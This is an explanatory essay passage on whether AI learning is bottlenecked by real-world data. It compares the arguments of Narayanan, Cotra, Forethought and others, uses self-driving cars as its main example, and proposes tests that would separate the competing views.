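Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI will have to learn many jobs the way it learned driving. He debated this with Ajeya Cotra, whose training formula appeared earlier, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). He thinks a system can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers won't always have to write rules for them, but it will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. That limits the speed of progress, since developers must wait for the cases to occur and people may not want to be test subjects. He also thinks the consequences of errors matter, so an agent that spends a customer's money has to be far more reliable than a tool that writes research reports, which can be useful despite its mistakes.

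Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations could replace most of this experience. She suggested that 10 million attempts at various video games might reduce the real-world examples needed to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. She also doubted that reliability requires huge amounts of data, since a system that learned quickly and noticed its own mistakes might become reliable without them.

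By her numbers, a case that occurs once in a million examples has only a 1 percent chance of appearing among 10,000, so the system would have to rely on transfer for nearly all such cases, working out the answers from general principles. It might do so where the answer follows from the law and the facts, but not where it depends on an arbitrary local rule, such as one court's unusual filing deadline. In those cases it would need to look up the rule or ask someone.

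Others expect models to keep needing large amounts of real-world data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the argument to AI research, where much of what researchers know exists only in their heads and some of the necessary data would have to come from studies that nobody has run. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and they would need more time to learn to use the new kind of data.

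In a 2026 essay replying to such arguments, the research organisation Forethought accepts that trained networks generalise poorly but argues that learning algorithms generalise well. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. If AI systems take over AI research and improve it rapidly, Forethought expects them to find algorithms that learn from as few examples as people do, or fewer. Developers could then record 1,000 people in each job for four months and collect about 300 years of experience.

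The examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not that it needs little data there. Robot models use transformers too, but one described earlier succeeded only 30 percent of the time from new starting poses, even after further training on over 20,000 varied demonstrations. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a program can apply the rules of chess and Go perfectly, but most jobs have no such simulator.

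Forethought's stronger argument is that people learn from far less data, so algorithms that do the same must be possible, and that developers could test candidates across very different digital tasks before trying them on physical ones. This doesn't establish that AI researchers would find such algorithms quickly. Forethought concedes that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, on which the rest of its forecast depends. It expects missing data to slow progress somewhat after that automation, because the systems will have invented techniques that no human has written about. It would be surprised if this and the difficulty of producing better-than-human data together more than doubled the time needed.

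In 300 years of recordings, an event that happens once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times. An event that happens once in 1,000 working years would have only a 28 percent chance of appearing at all, although it would happen about 100 times a year in a profession of 100,000 people.

Learning to drive may take far less data than showing that the learner drives safely. A thousand professional drivers recorded for four months at 25 miles per hour would cover about 17 million miles. An efficient learner could perhaps learn to drive from that, but its developer would need 16 times as many miles without a death to show that it was as safe as a human driver. Forethought's estimate that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of such rapid progress is therefore more plausible for jobs in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

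Forethought also considers whether companies would share their data, which may be their main advantage over competitors. Forethought expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them, though it would then learn more slowly than with pooled data. Some knowledge may be specific to one role, and the system would then have to learn it from the one person who does that job.

### Two comparisons with human drivers

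Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with many orders of magnitude less data than Waymo needed. But those 20 hours follow at least 16 years of learning to see, to judge distance and speed, and to predict what other people will do. At 14 waking hours a day, that is about 80,000 hours of experience, in which most teenagers learn things they will need as drivers, such as that a child may run after a ball.

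Most of a teenager's experience came from outside the driving seat, where it was easy to collect. This weakens the comparison as evidence that people can learn a job from almost nothing, but it supports Cotra's point about transfer. It is still unclear whether games, code and simulations can give an AI system equally useful experience. The 20 hours also don't show that the teenager can handle events most drivers meet once in decades. Society accepts a short driving test partly because it has long experience of how newly licensed people drive, which it lacks for a new kind of AI.

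Waymo's mileage is also a misleading measure of how much driving a car needs to learn from. Its 271.3 million driverless miles are more than 500,000 times the 500 miles a teenager covers in 20 hours at 25 miles per hour. But Waymo drove all of those miles after deciding that the software was ready to drive alone. The cars carry paying passengers, and the company can use the miles as evidence of safety and to find new failures. The total doesn't show how few miles would have been enough for training.

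Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor use driving as an example of slow learning in the real world. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, while self-driving cars took many years, because safety limits how quickly developers can try something, learn from the result and try again. The comparison applies well to surgery or running a power station, but less well to jobs such as drafting reports, where someone can check the result before it does any harm.

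### Observations that would separate the two views

Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against his view would be a system that learned, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. It would also persuade him if a small team built a truly reliable shopping agent, even a slow and expensive one, because he expects costs to fall quickly. In April 2025, he had seen no sign that more computation alone could produce such results.

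Learning speed is harder to measure, since outsiders rarely know what a model's training data included. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a test in which a model uses a phrasebook to learn a language that was absent from its training data. They agreed that human-level fluency would be the convincing result, but the existing study had not tested for it.

The strongest evidence for Forethought's argument would be a learning method, developed on coding and mathematics, that also learned specialist accounting software or an old government computer system from about as many examples as a new employee needs. If each field still needed its own large collection of expert recordings, Reed and Patel would seem to be right.

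If systems have to learn rare cases on the job, a system new to a workplace should fail on them often and improve mainly as it encounters them. If general ability is enough, it should handle most of them from the start, apart from arbitrary exceptions. A driverless service moving to a city with heavy snow would test this. The number of snowy miles its cars needed before they drove as safely as in Phoenix would be direct evidence of how far their earlier learning transferred.
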